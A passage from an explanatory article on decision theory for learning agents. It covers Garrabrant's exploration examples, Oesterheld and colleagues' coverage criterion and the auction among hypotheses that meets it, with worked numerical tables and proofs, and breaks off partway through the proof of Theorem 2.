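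Each of these rounds settles the contracts on taking 10. The rich trader sold them for almost nothing and owes 1 on each, so it eventually runs out of money. The expected reward for taking 10 then rises, and the agent starts taking it. Garrabrant notes that the share of rounds in which the agent takes 5 keeps returning to about ε or less. If that share is 1 per cent, the agent earns 0.995 a round on average.

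Exploration is dangerous if some option is disastrous. An agent that takes a fatal option with probability 0.01 in each decision has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 decisions. The agent could explore less over time, for example by trying each option with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. It would then try each option only about 14 times in the first million rounds, although the expected number of tries would still grow without limit. This makes the average loss from exploring negligible if no option is fatal, but trying a fatal option even once would destroy the agent.

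### When the reward depends on the prediction

Garrabrant thinks exploration has a more serious flaw. An agent that explores may take an option either because it expects that option to turn out best or because the exploration rule requires it, and an environment that predicts the agent may respond differently in the two cases.

He changes the reward to

(*a* + 100*p*)/1,000,

where *a* is 5 or 10, depending on what the agent takes, and *p* is the market's probability that it takes 5. The agent gets slightly more for taking 10, but much more if the market expected it to take 5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows no more than the agent does. An agent that always took 5 and that the market expected to do so would earn 0.105 a round. An agent that always took 10 would earn only 0.01.

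With exploration, the agent learns to take 10. Suppose it starts by taking 5 in 99 per cent of rounds, so *p* is about 0.99. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so *p* is just as high in the rounds when it takes 10, and those rounds pay 0.005 more. The agent concludes that 10 is better and takes it more often. The market then lowers *p*, which reduces the reward for both options, but 10 still pays 0.005 more.

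| Market's probability that the agent takes 5 | Reward for taking 5 | Reward for taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The agent ends up in the bottom row. Its tests accurately measure the reward for taking 10 when the market predicted 5, but that reward disappears once the agent regularly takes 10. If a more powerful predictor could predict each exploration, the reward would be 0.105 for taking 5 and 0.01 for taking 10 even in the test rounds, and the agent would learn to take 5.

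The prisoner's dilemma leads to a similar result. Suppose two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent starts by cooperating, and its opponent, which has about the same computing power, tries to predict the agent and copy it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's occasional exploratory defections, so it cooperates even then, and the agent gets 1 instead of 0.6. The agent therefore learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both get 0.2.

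As with regret, someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may see nothing wrong with these results, since the agent responds correctly to a prediction it can't change.

Oesterheld and colleagues considered basing a theory of choice on a logical inductor's probabilities, and they cite Garrabrant's example to explain why simply maximizing expected reward fails. Randomizing over actions would deal with the untested options, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to require randomization. They do conjecture that logical inductors with randomization or pseudorandomization could be used to build agents that meet the criterion they propose.

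### Biased tests

Even an agent that tests all its hypotheses forever can reach the wrong conclusion, because the results depend on when the tests take place. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with the law of effect, the principle from animal psychology that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. An agent that rarely faces the same situation twice could apply the law to whole policies, following a policy more often if high rewards have accompanied it.

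In one example, the options in each round are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward is the number it chooses. The agent tests two policies. The first always picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest number. Given the same options, the first policy never does worse than the second, but it can easily have a lower average reward in the tests.

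Suppose the options give rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. The first policy always takes the larger reward, for an average of 0.65. The second takes 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds, for an average of 0.5. If the agent tests the first policy only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, it sees rewards of 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second. It therefore adopts the second policy, which is worse, even though it tested both equally often and recorded every reward correctly.

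The agent could avoid the mistake by testing both policies on rounds that are alike in all relevant respects, but it doesn't know which respects are relevant. Alternating between the policies would work if rich and poor rounds came in no particular order, but it fails here because the rounds alternate too. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that every deterministic test schedule gives misleading results on some series of decisions. Anyone who can run the agent's schedule in advance can construct such a series by offering small numbers whenever the first policy is due for a test and large numbers whenever the second is.

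A hypothesis can also benefit from a predictable test schedule. Suppose an agent judges its hypotheses only by tests held every tenth round. A hypothesis that recommends the largest number in those rounds and the smallest in all others will have a perfect record, and an agent that trusts the record will do as badly as possible in 90 per cent of rounds.

If the agent chooses which policy to test by tossing a coin that is independent of the environment, the bias disappears in the long run. Each policy then gets about half of its tests in poor rounds and half in rich ones. The first policy averages 0.65 and the second 0.5, so the agent adopts the first. Randomized controlled trials in medicine use the same principle to prevent doctors from giving one treatment mainly to healthier patients.

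An agent without such a coin needs another way to account for the difference between poor and rich rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues have each hypothesis promise a reward along with its recommendation. The policy of picking the largest number can then promise 0.4 in a poor round and 0.9 in a rich one. The agent compares each reward with the promise for that round, so a test in a poor round no longer counts against the policy.

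## The coverage criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues build their criterion on this comparison between rewards and promises. The criterion requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average, and it allows the agent to keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the hypothesis keeps failing its tests.

### The definitions

In round *t*, the agent chooses an option *c*<sub>t</sub> and gives an estimate *e*<sub>t</sub> of the reward *r*<sub>t</sub> it will receive. A hypothesis *h* recommends an option *h*<sub>t</sub> and promises a reward *p*<sub>t</sub> for taking it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld compared a hypothesis to someone watching a chess game who recommends a knight move and says the move will bring 0.6 points on average.

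The table shows an agent over six rounds. Option A gives 0.5 whenever the agent takes it, and option B gives 0.3. The hypothesis recommends B in every round.

| Round | Agent's estimate | Choice | Reward | Promise for B | Does the agent reject the hypothesis? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | B | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes | −0.5 |
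| 4 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.4 | No | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | B | 0.3 | 0.8 | No | −1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes | −1 |

The agent's cumulative overestimation after *T* rounds is

Overestimation(*T*) = Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> (*e*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub>).

In the table, the total overestimation is 0.6, with 0.1 from round 2 and 0.5 from round 5. An agent does not overestimate if Overestimation(*T*)/*T* falls to zero or below in the long run, even if the total keeps growing. For example, an agent that expects 0.5 too much in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is otherwise accurate, has a total of 50 after 10,000 rounds, but the average is only 0.005 a round and shrinks toward zero. Estimates that are too low don't break the condition.

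The agent rejects a hypothesis in round *t* if

*p*<sub>t</sub> > *e*<sub>t</sub>.

It does so in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 6. Rejection depends only on comparing two numbers, so the agent can reject a hypothesis and still take the option that hypothesis recommends, as in round 2.

A test set is a set *M* of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option:

*c*<sub>t</sub> = *h*<sub>t</sub> for every *t* in *M*.

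The largest test set in the table consists of rounds 2 and 5. The agent's reason for taking the option doesn't matter, and *M* doesn't have to include every round in which the two agree.

The hypothesis's empirical record on *M* after *T* rounds is

Record(*T*) = Σ<sub>t in M, t≤T</sub> (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>).

Each test of the hypothesis brought 0.3 against a promise of 0.8, so its record is −1 after round 5.

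Now let *B* be the set of rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent covers the hypothesis with test set *M* if

*B* is finite, or Record(*T*) → −∞ as *T* runs through the rounds in *B*.

In other words, for any number *K*, the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely many times while the hypothesis's record is above −*K*. At the four rejections in the table, the record is 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. If the agent kept rejecting the hypothesis but never took B again, the record would stay at −1 and the agent would not cover the hypothesis.

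An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for a pool of hypotheses if it does not overestimate and it covers every hypothesis in the pool, each with its own test set. This use of "coverage" is unrelated to the one in statistics, where the word means the probability that a prediction interval or set contains the next observation, as in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

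A single test can lower a record by at most 1, so a record that falls without limit requires infinitely many tests, though they can be very rare. If the agent in the table tested the hypothesis only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make 20 tests in the first million rounds. The record would fall to −10, and the agent would end up with 4 less than if it had always taken A. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the tests can never stop altogether because an excellent hypothesis might have had bad luck in its first hundred rounds, and an agent that gave up on it would never find out.

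The criterion does not require the agent to test a hypothesis that outpromises it only finitely many times. Suppose the options are a sure 1/3 and a sure 2/3, and a hypothesis recommends 1/3 and promises 1/3. The promise is accurate, but it never exceeds the estimate of an agent that expects 2/3, so that agent can ignore the hypothesis. A hypothesis can also specialize by promising 0 in most rounds. It might make a serious promise only once in 10,000 rounds, for one kind of decision, and the agent must still cover it. By contrast, Oesterheld noted in the same interview that regret minimizers generally learn only which expert is best overall.

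### Why the agent needs both conditions

An agent that only has to avoid overestimating can choose anything. In the five-and-ten problem, it can take the $5 in every round, estimate 0.5 and be right each time. Its estimates don't even have to be sensible. If it takes a sure amount in every round and always estimates the previous round's amount, its errors add up to the first estimate minus the last reward, which is at most 1.

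An agent that only has to cover its hypotheses can also choose anything, as long as it estimates 1 in every round. No promise can exceed 1, so the agent never rejects a hypothesis and never has to test one.

Together, the two conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the pool contains a hypothesis that always recommends the $10 and promises 1. If the agent keeps estimating 0.5, it rejects this hypothesis in every round and has to test it. Each test gives a reward of 1, so the record stays at 0 and the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. It must therefore estimate 1 from some round on. If it then kept taking the $5, it would overestimate by 0.5 in each of those rounds, so it has to take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

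Neither condition directly specifies which option the agent should take. Coverage requires the estimate to be at least as high as every promise that survives testing, and the ban on overestimation requires the agent to earn that much. The agent can do so by taking a different option from the one the hypothesis recommends.

### Betting on digits of π

In the main example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent chooses in each round *t* between a sure amount *x*<sub>t</sub> and the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit of π, which it can't predict better than chance. The criterion leads the agent to take the digit when *x*<sub>t</sub> is below 1/2 and the sure amount when it is above. To see how, suppose *x*<sub>t</sub> alternates between 0.3 and 0.8.

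An agent that does not overestimate but has an empty pool might always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which average 1/2, as the digits do. It might even take the digit when the sure amount is 0.8 and take the sure amount when it is 0.3, earning only 0.4 a round.

Now we add the hypothesis that always recommends the sure amount and promises *x*<sub>t</sub>. Its record is 0 on every test set, because following it always earns exactly *x*<sub>t</sub>. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on must estimate at least *x*<sub>t</sub>. These estimates average at least 0.55, so the agent has to earn at least 0.55 a round, which it could do by always taking the sure amount.

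Next, suppose we add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, such as 0.49. To reject this hypothesis infinitely often, the agent would have to test it infinitely often. The tested digits average 1/2 as long as the timing of the tests is unrelated to the digits, so each test adds 0.01 to the record on average. After 1,000 tests the record is about 10, and it rises without limit instead of falling. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and must eventually estimate at least 0.49 in every round. If the pool contains such hypotheses with promises arbitrarily close to 1/2, the agent's estimates must in the long run be at least the larger of 1/2 and *x*<sub>t</sub>. This lower bound alternates between 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.65.

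| Policy | Average reward | Hypothesis that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount at 0.3, digit at 0.8 | 0.40 | "Take the sure amount" |
| Always the digit | 0.50 | "Take the sure amount" |
| Always the sure amount | 0.55 | "Take the digit" |
| Digit at 0.3, sure amount at 0.8 | 0.65 | None |

Only the last policy earns 0.65, so the agent must follow it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Neither hypothesis recommends this policy, since each recommends the same kind of option every time. The agent has to combine their recommendations because it must match whichever promise is higher.

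The small margin below 1/2 matters because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 1/2 would behave like a gambler's total winnings on a fair coin, which eventually fall below any given level. An agent that rejected the hypothesis only when its record reached a new low could therefore keep rejecting it forever.

The argument also depends on how the agent selects its tests. By definition, a test set can be any collection of rounds in which the choice matched the recommendation, including one that somebody picks after seeing the rewards. If only the rounds in which the digit was 0 counted as tests, every promise above zero would have a record that falls without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore treat the test sets as part of the agent, so an agent that runs within a certain time limit must also list the hypotheses it is testing in each round within that limit. This prevents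 an agent that can't predict the digits from selecting only the rounds with a 0 as tests.

### Options with a guaranteed payoff

The hypothesis that recommends the sure amount needs no assumption about the test set, because its record is 0 whichever rounds the set contains. Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. Suppose every round includes an option *a*<sub>t</sub> that gives a reward of at least *L*<sub>t</sub> if the agent takes it, and that sufficiently fast programs can identify *a*<sub>t</sub> and compute *L*<sub>t</sub>. If an agent meets the criterion for the pool of all sufficiently fast hypotheses, its average reward in the long run is at least the average of *L*<sub>t</sub>.

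The proof has five steps:

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends *a*<sub>t</sub> and promises *L*<sub>t</sub>. It is in the pool, because a fast program can work out both.
2. In every round of any test set, the agent took *a*<sub>t</sub> and received at least *L*<sub>t</sub>. Each term *r*<sub>t</sub> − *L*<sub>t</sub> is therefore zero or more, and the record is never negative.
3. A record that is never negative can't fall without limit. Since the agent covers the hypothesis, it rejects it in only finitely many rounds. Call their number *N*. In all other rounds, *e*<sub>t</sub> ≥ *L*<sub>t</sub>.
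4. In each of the *N* exceptional rounds, the estimate falls short of *L*<sub>t</sub> by at most 1. So after *T* rounds, the average estimate is at least the average of *L*<sub>t</sub> minus *N*/*T*.
5. The agent does not overestimate, so in the long run its average reward is at least its average estimate. As *T* grows, *N*/*T* goes to zero, and the result follows.

For example, if the agent rejects the hypothesis in a total of 200 rounds, these rounds lower the guarantee by 0.2 after 1,000 rounds and by 0.002 after 100,000.

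The guaranteed option can differ from round to round, and *L*<sub>t</sub> can be 0 in rounds without a useful guarantee. But some fast program must be able to find the guaranteed option. Suppose one option in each round is certain to give a reward of 0.9, but identifying it requires factoring an enormous number. No fast hypothesis can recommend that option reliably, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to get 0.9.

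### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the sure option pays 1/2, and the risky option pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the sure one. The theorem applies with *L*<sub>t</sub> = 1/2 because following the hypothesis "take the sure option and expect 1/2" always yields 1/2. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least 1/2 in every round and earn at least 1/2 on average. Since a deterministic agent gets nothing from the risky option, it must take the sure one in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

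Under this criterion, the agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1, because each test of it gives 0 and lowers its record by 1. When regret is calculated, by contrast, that option counts as worth 1 whenever the agent doesn't choose it.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that the original Adversarial Offer, in which a seller predicts which of two boxes a buyer will choose, is unrealizable. This doesn't affect the argument for the simplified offer, because a machine that pays 1/2 for the sure option and 0 for the risky one gives a deterministic agent exactly the rewards described, without predicting anything. The agent's rewards are the same whether or not the risky option would have paid 1 in other rounds.

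The theorem also applies to the version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret led an agent to its lowest reward. The first option there gives 1/4 + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes it. For a deterministic agent, *p* is 1 whenever it takes the first option, so the option then gives 3/4. By the theorem, the agent averages at least 3/4, compared with 1/4 for the agent that minimized regret.

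### Immunity to money extraction

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the theorem as immunity to schemes for extracting money. If an agent that meets the criterion can always take a guaranteed payoff, it learns to earn at least that much on average. In the original Adversarial Offer, buying a full box gains $2, buying an empty one loses $1, and declining costs nothing. Rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, a full box is worth 1, an empty box 0 and declining 1/3. If the seller predicts the buyer's choice correctly 75 per cent of the time, each purchase is worth 1/4 on average. Since declining guarantees 1/3, the agent learns to average at least 1/3, so its average loss in dollars goes to zero.

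The guarantee depends on the agent being able to decline the game. A deterministic agent that plays matching pennies against an opponent with a copy of its program gets 0 whether it chooses heads or tails. It can meet the criterion while losing every round if it estimates its reward as 0 and rejects every hypothesis that promises more after repeated failed tests. If the rules also let it sit out a round for a sure reward of 1/2, the theorem implies that it learns to sit out almost every round.

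The immunity also applies only to average losses. Suppose the pool for the Simplified Adversarial Offer contains a hypothesis that always recommends the risky option and promises 0.9. The agent never earns more than 1/2 and doesn't overestimate, so its estimate must be below 0.9 infinitely often. It therefore rejects this hypothesis infinitely often, and must take the risky option infinitely often to test it. If a seller gains 1/2 whenever the agent takes the risky option and loses nothing otherwise, the seller's total winnings grow without limit.

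The agent is exploitable by the definition used for logical inductors, which forbids unlimited profit at limited risk. If it makes these tests only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the seller wins 10 in the first million rounds, while the agent earns nearly 500,000. But no agent that meets the criterion can keep the total loss below a fixed limit here. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld contrasted this with a prediction market, which can try out an unproven trader almost for free by giving it very little money, whereas an agent can test a recommendation only by acting on it.

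### How promises remove the bias from tests

In the earlier example of poor and rich rounds, the policy of taking the largest number has promises of 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. Its record is 0 whichever rounds the agent tests it in, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as these promises, and the agent must earn 0.65 a round on average. The inferior policy takes 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. If its promises are accurate, they never exceed the agent's estimates, so the agent has no reason to test it.

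This works only if some hypothesis identifies the high-reward rounds. Suppose one option gives 0.2 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and the alternative is a sure 0.4. A crude hypothesis always recommends the varying option and promises 0.5. Over all rounds, the option averages 0.6, more than the hypothesis promises. But if the agent tests the hypothesis only in odd rounds, its record falls by 0.3 each time, and the agent can reject it forever. If the only other hypothesis in the pool recommends the sure 0.4, the agent can meet the criterion by taking that option in almost every round.

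A larger pool prevents this. A hypothesis that promises 0.2 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds has a record of 0 on every test set, so the agent can't keep rejecting it forever. Together with the hypothesis for the sure 0.4, it forces the agent's average up to 0.7. A fast program can easily tell odd rounds from even ones, so any pool of all reasonably fast programs contains such a hypothesis. More generally, if the agent's tests favour poor rounds according to a pattern that a fast program can detect, some hypothesis can adjust its promises to that pattern.

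An adversarial hypothesis that behaves well only in tested rounds can also make promises. Suppose the options are always 0.2 and 0.9, and the agent tests its hypotheses only in every tenth round. The hypothesis recommends 0.9 and promises 0.9 in those rounds, and recommends 0.2 and promises 1 in all others. Its record stays at 0 because the agent never tests it in the rounds where it overpromises.

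The coverage criterion rules out this schedule. The hypothesis promises 1 in nine rounds out of ten, and the agent can't match that without overestimating, because no option gives more than 0.9. The agent therefore rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, and the criterion requires the record at those rejections to fall. For that to happen, the agent has to test the hypothesis in rounds when it promises 1. Each of these tests lowers the record by 0.8.

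The hypothesis could also build up its record by recommending 0.9 and promising 0 in easy rounds, which would add 0.9 each time. But the agent may leave such rounds out of its test set. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that removing rounds with a promise of 0 never stops an agent from covering a hypothesis, since tests in those rounds can only raise the record.

If a hypothesis could predict every test, it could avoid making inflated promises in tested rounds, and an agent could cover it only by estimating 1 almost always. To meet the criterion, an agent therefore has to run tests that the hypotheses in its pool can't all predict, for example by holding an auction among them in every round.

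### Why untaken options don't matter

The definitions use only estimates, promises and received rewards. The record includes only rounds in which the agent took the recommended option, so *r*<sub>t</sub> is always the reward that the hypothesis made its promise about. Someone who watches the agent and runs the hypothesis alongside it can therefore calculate the record after any number of rounds without knowing what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

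This is possible only because the agent tests its hypotheses by acting on them. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of advice to exercise more. Someone who ignores the advice never learns whether it was right. Oesterheld (2018) had argued in an earlier note, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, that claims about untaken options are untestable. He showed that a learner who repeats whatever earned high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. An agent that meets the coverage criterion likewise agrees with the evidential rule on the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

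A false belief that an option is bad also loses its effect. An agent that searched for proofs could convince itself that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and then never take it. Under the coverage criterion, a hypothesis that promises 0 for the $10 has no influence, because its promise never exceeds the agent's estimate. Any hypothesis that promises more for the $10 than the agent expects will make the agent try it. Similarly, one prior kept Hutter's agent AIXI pressing one button by predicting disaster for the other. An agent that meets the criterion would still test the other button if some hypothesis kept promising a high reward for it.

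This is a drawback when the prediction of disaster is correct, because the agent will still take the harmful option infinitely often as long as a hypothesis keeps recommending it with promises above the agent's estimates.

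## An auction that meets the criterion

To meet the coverage criterion, an agent has to keep testing hypotheses that promise more reward than it expects. Many of these promises are false, and the agent can't let the tests lower its average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can do both by holding an auction among its hypotheses in every round. The hypotheses bid in a virtual currency for control of the agent's choice, and those that promise more reward than they deliver run out of currency.

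Their Theorem 1 assumes that some program can list all the hypotheses in the pool and that each hypothesis is computable. Under these assumptions, some program doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the pool. The theorem assumes nothing about the decisions or the rewards, so it holds even if the environment is much faster than the agent and predicts everything the agent does.

### Bids, wealth and allowances

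The agent numbers its hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps an account of each one's wealth, starting at 0. A round has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Its bid is the promise or its current wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent got.
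4. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives an allowance.

If *w*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) is the wealth of hypothesis *i* at the start of round *t*, and *A*(*t*, *i*) is its allowance, then

*w*<sub>t+1</sub>(*i*) = *w*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) + *A*(*t*, *i*) + (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *e*<sub>t</sub> if *i* won the round).

The payments are only bookkeeping and don't reduce the agent's reward. Oesterheld and colleagues chose an auction in which the winner pays its own bid because this format is simple, and they note that other formats would also work.

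A hypothesis whose promises are accurate gets back exactly what it pays, so its wealth never falls. One that promises too much loses money each time it wins, while one that promises too little makes a profit when it wins but can be outbid by a more accurate rival.

The allowances pay for tests, and they have to meet two conditions. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount over time, and the total paid out to all hypotheses must fall to zero per round on average. The example in the proof is

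*A*(*t*, *i*) = 1/(*t* × *i*²).

Hypothesis 1 receives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive rounds. Its total is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million, and keeps growing. Hypothesis 3 receives a ninth as much. The whole pool, even if it is infinite, receives about 1.64/*t* in round *t*.

When Oesterheld explained the auction to Filan, he began with a simpler version in which a finite number of hypotheses start with 100 virtual dollars each. If they receive no further income, a good but unlucky hypothesis could go broke and never get another chance. If every hypothesis in an infinite pool started with $10, there would always be new ones with money to spend on nonsense, and Oesterheld said the auction would be "chaos".

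### Why the agent does not overestimate

No hypothesis bids more than it has, so no account ever falls below zero. Money enters the accounts through allowances and rewards, and leaves them only through winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. After *T* rounds, therefore,

total wealth = total allowances + Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *e*<sub>t</sub>).

The last term is the agent's cumulative overestimation with its sign reversed. Since total wealth can't be negative,

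Overestimation(*T*) ≤ total allowances.

With the allowances above, the agent can overestimate by at most 12.3 in total over the first 1,000 rounds, or about 0.012 a round. Over a million rounds, the limit is 23.7, or about 0.00002 a round. The average overestimate is zero or below in the limit, as the criterion requires.

### Why the agent covers every hypothesis

For each hypothesis, let the test set be the rounds in which it won the auction. This set is valid because the agent follows the winner's recommendation. Suppose the agent rejects hypothesis *i* infinitely often, and let *a*<sub>T</sub> be the total allowance that *i* has received before round *T*.

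1. If the agent rejects *i* in round *T*, then *i* promises more than the agent's estimate. The estimate is the highest bid, so *i* must have bid less than it promised. This happens only when its wealth is smaller than its promise, and hence less than 1.
2. Since *i* has received *a*<sub>T</sub> in allowances and has less than 1 left, it has lost more than *a*<sub>T</sub> − 1 in the rounds it won.
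3. In each of those rounds, *i* lost its bid minus the reward. Its record falls by its promise minus the reward, which is at least as much. The record before round *T* is therefore below 1 − *a*<sub>T</sub>, and round *T* itself can add at most 1.
4. As *T* grows, *a*<sub>T</sub> grows without limit. The record at the rejections therefore falls without limit, and the agent covers *i*.

The published proof assumes the winner pays its full promise, but the algorithm charges only the capped bid. The third step accounts for the difference, and the conclusion is the same.

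The proof also shows how the allowances lead to tests. If a hypothesis stopped winning auctions, its allowances would build up until it had at least 1. It could then always bid its full promise, so the agent's estimate would be at least as high as that promise and the agent would no longer reject it. A hypothesis that keeps outpromising the agent must therefore keep winning auctions.

The auction also removes the weakness of a fixed test schedule, under which a hypothesis could make accurate promises in the tested rounds and absurd ones in the rest. A hypothesis with enough money to back an absurd promise gets tested on it, unless another hypothesis bids at least as much. A promise that the hypothesis doesn't have the money to back has no effect on the agent's estimate.

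### The auction on the Simplified Adversarial Offer

The Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a deterministic agent gets 1/2 from the sure option and 0 from the risky one, shows how rare the tests of a false hypothesis become. Let the pool contain two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis 1, the honest one, recommends the sure option and promises 1/2.
- Hypothesis 2, the false one, recommends the risky option and promises 1.

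The figures below are an illustration and don't come from the paper. The allowance is 1/(*t* × *i*²). The honest hypothesis wins the opening tie, when neither hypothesis has any money.

| Round | Honest bid | False bid | Agent's choice | Reward | False hypothesis's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Sure | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | Sure | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Sure | 0.5 | 0 |
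| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | Sure | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | Risky | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.050 | Sure | 0.5 | −1 |
| 33 | 0.5 | 0.494 | Sure | 0.5 | −1 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 0.501 | Risky | 0 | −2 |
| 249 | 0.5 | 0.501 | Risky | 0 | −3 |

In round 1, the honest hypothesis pays nothing and receives 0.5, plus an allowance of 1. From then on, it can always afford its full bid of 0.5, and it gets that amount back each time it wins. The false hypothesis has only its allowances, which are 1/4, 1/8, 1/12 and so on. By round 5 they add up to 0.521, which is enough to win. The agent takes the risky option and gets nothing, and the false hypothesis is left with only that round's allowance of 0.05.

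After each win, the false hypothesis has to save up again from smaller allowances. It wins in rounds 5, 34, 249, 1,837 and 13,571, so each winning round number is about 7.4 times the previous one. It wins seven times in the first million rounds, and the agent loses 3.5 out of a possible 500,000 as a result. The agent rejects the hypothesis in every round, even those it wins, because its bid is always below its promise of 1. Coverage allows the agent to keep rejecting the hypothesis because the tests never end.

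The accounts also agree with the bound on overestimation. In the first 249 rounds, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by about 1.02 in total, while the allowances total 7.62. The difference of 6.60 is the combined wealth of the two hypotheses, nearly all of which belongs to the honest one.

Other allowances would change the result. If each hypothesis received a constant 1/*i*² per round, the false one would get 1/4 each time. It would win every third round even if it lost every tie, and the agent would average 1/3 instead of 1/2. If the allowance were 1/(*t*² × *i*²), the false hypothesis would receive only about 0.41 in total and would never win. That would do no harm here, but the agent would also never try a hypothesis in the same position that correctly predicted 0.9.

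The order of the list matters too. If the two hypotheses swapped places, the false one would receive four times as much and win about 26 of the first million rounds.

### Constant overpromisers

The false hypothesis in this example is the simplest kind of adversarial hypothesis, one that always promises the maximum and never delivers it. An infinite pool contains any number of them, so the agent might seem to face an endless series of useless tests.

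The limit on total allowances prevents this. Suppose hypotheses 2, 3, 4 and so on all recommend the risky option and promise 1. From round 2 onward, each time one of them wins, its balance falls by at least 1/2, because the honest hypothesis bids that much, and none of them recovers any of it. They receive about 9.3 in total over the first million rounds, so they can win at most 18 times.

Bad hypotheses far down the list hardly matter. Hypothesis 100 needs more than 0.5 to win, and the number of rounds its allowances take to reach that amount has more than 2,000 digits. A good hypothesis in the same place would wait just as long if it had to outbid 0.5 and had no other income. The agent's protection against bad hypotheses therefore also slows its discovery of good ones. Oesterheld told Filan that the designer has to strike a balance, because higher allowances get a good hypothesis tested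 sooner but also fund more bad ones afterwards.

### Savers

A more sophisticated hypothesis could promise too little for a while, build up wealth and then spend it on false promises. Suppose this hypothesis is the only one in the pool, and ignore the allowances. For 100 rounds, it recommends the sure option and promises 0.1 each time. It gains 0.4 per round and ends up with 40. For the next 40 rounds, it recommends the risky option and promises 1 each time, until its wealth runs out.

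The agent earns 50 over these 140 rounds, an average of 0.36, although always taking the sure option would have earned 0.5 a round. The criterion permits this because the agent hasn't overestimated on the whole (its estimates also add up to 50) and it covers the only hypothesis in its pool.

Competition from the honest hypothesis prevents the saver from building up its wealth. Once the honest hypothesis can afford to bid 1/2, the saver has to bid at least that much to win. Neither option ever pays the agent more than 1/2, so these wins can't increase the saver's wealth. The most it could gain is 1/2, by winning the opening tie with a bid of 0, which is enough to cover roughly one extra false promise.

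In other decision problems, a saver might profit because it can find rewards that no other hypothesis can. Suppose a sure 0.5 is always available, and in 100 rounds the saver identifies an option that yields 0.9. It bids 0.51 in each of these rounds, which beats the hypothesis that recommends the sure 0.5, and saves 0.39 per round, or 39 in total. It can then win 76 later rounds by bidding 0.51 on options that yield nothing. The agent earns 90 in these 176 rounds, slightly more than the 88 it would have earned from the sure option.

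The saver can therefore waste the extra reward it earned, but it can't bring the agent's long-run average below 0.5, because the coverage criterion guarantees that much whenever a sure 0.5 is available.

A larger pool also protects the extra reward. If the saver is a fast program, another fast program finds the same options, promises the full 0.9 for them and promises 0 in all other rounds. Once this program has enough money, it outbids the saver on those options, and the saver can no longer profit from them. Oesterheld compared this to a competitive market, where profit margins disappear. If rewards are fully predictable, the winning hypothesis "will just barely survive".

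### The diagonal hypothesis

Neither overpromisers nor savers can avoid being tested, but a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice before making its recommendation could. In rounds with at least two options and an estimate below 1, this diagonal hypothesis recommends an option the agent won't take and promises 1. In all other rounds it promises 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this hypothesis to prove Theorem 2, which limits how fast an agent can be. Let the pool contain all hypotheses that run within a constant multiple of a budget *g*(*t*), and suppose an agent covers them all. Suppose also that there are infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1. Then the agent itself can't run within a constant multiple of *g*(*t*). The proof assumes that it can and derives a contradiction:

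1. The diagonal hypothesis only has to run the agent and pick a different option, so it also runs within a constant multiple of *g*(*t*). It therefore belongs to the pool.
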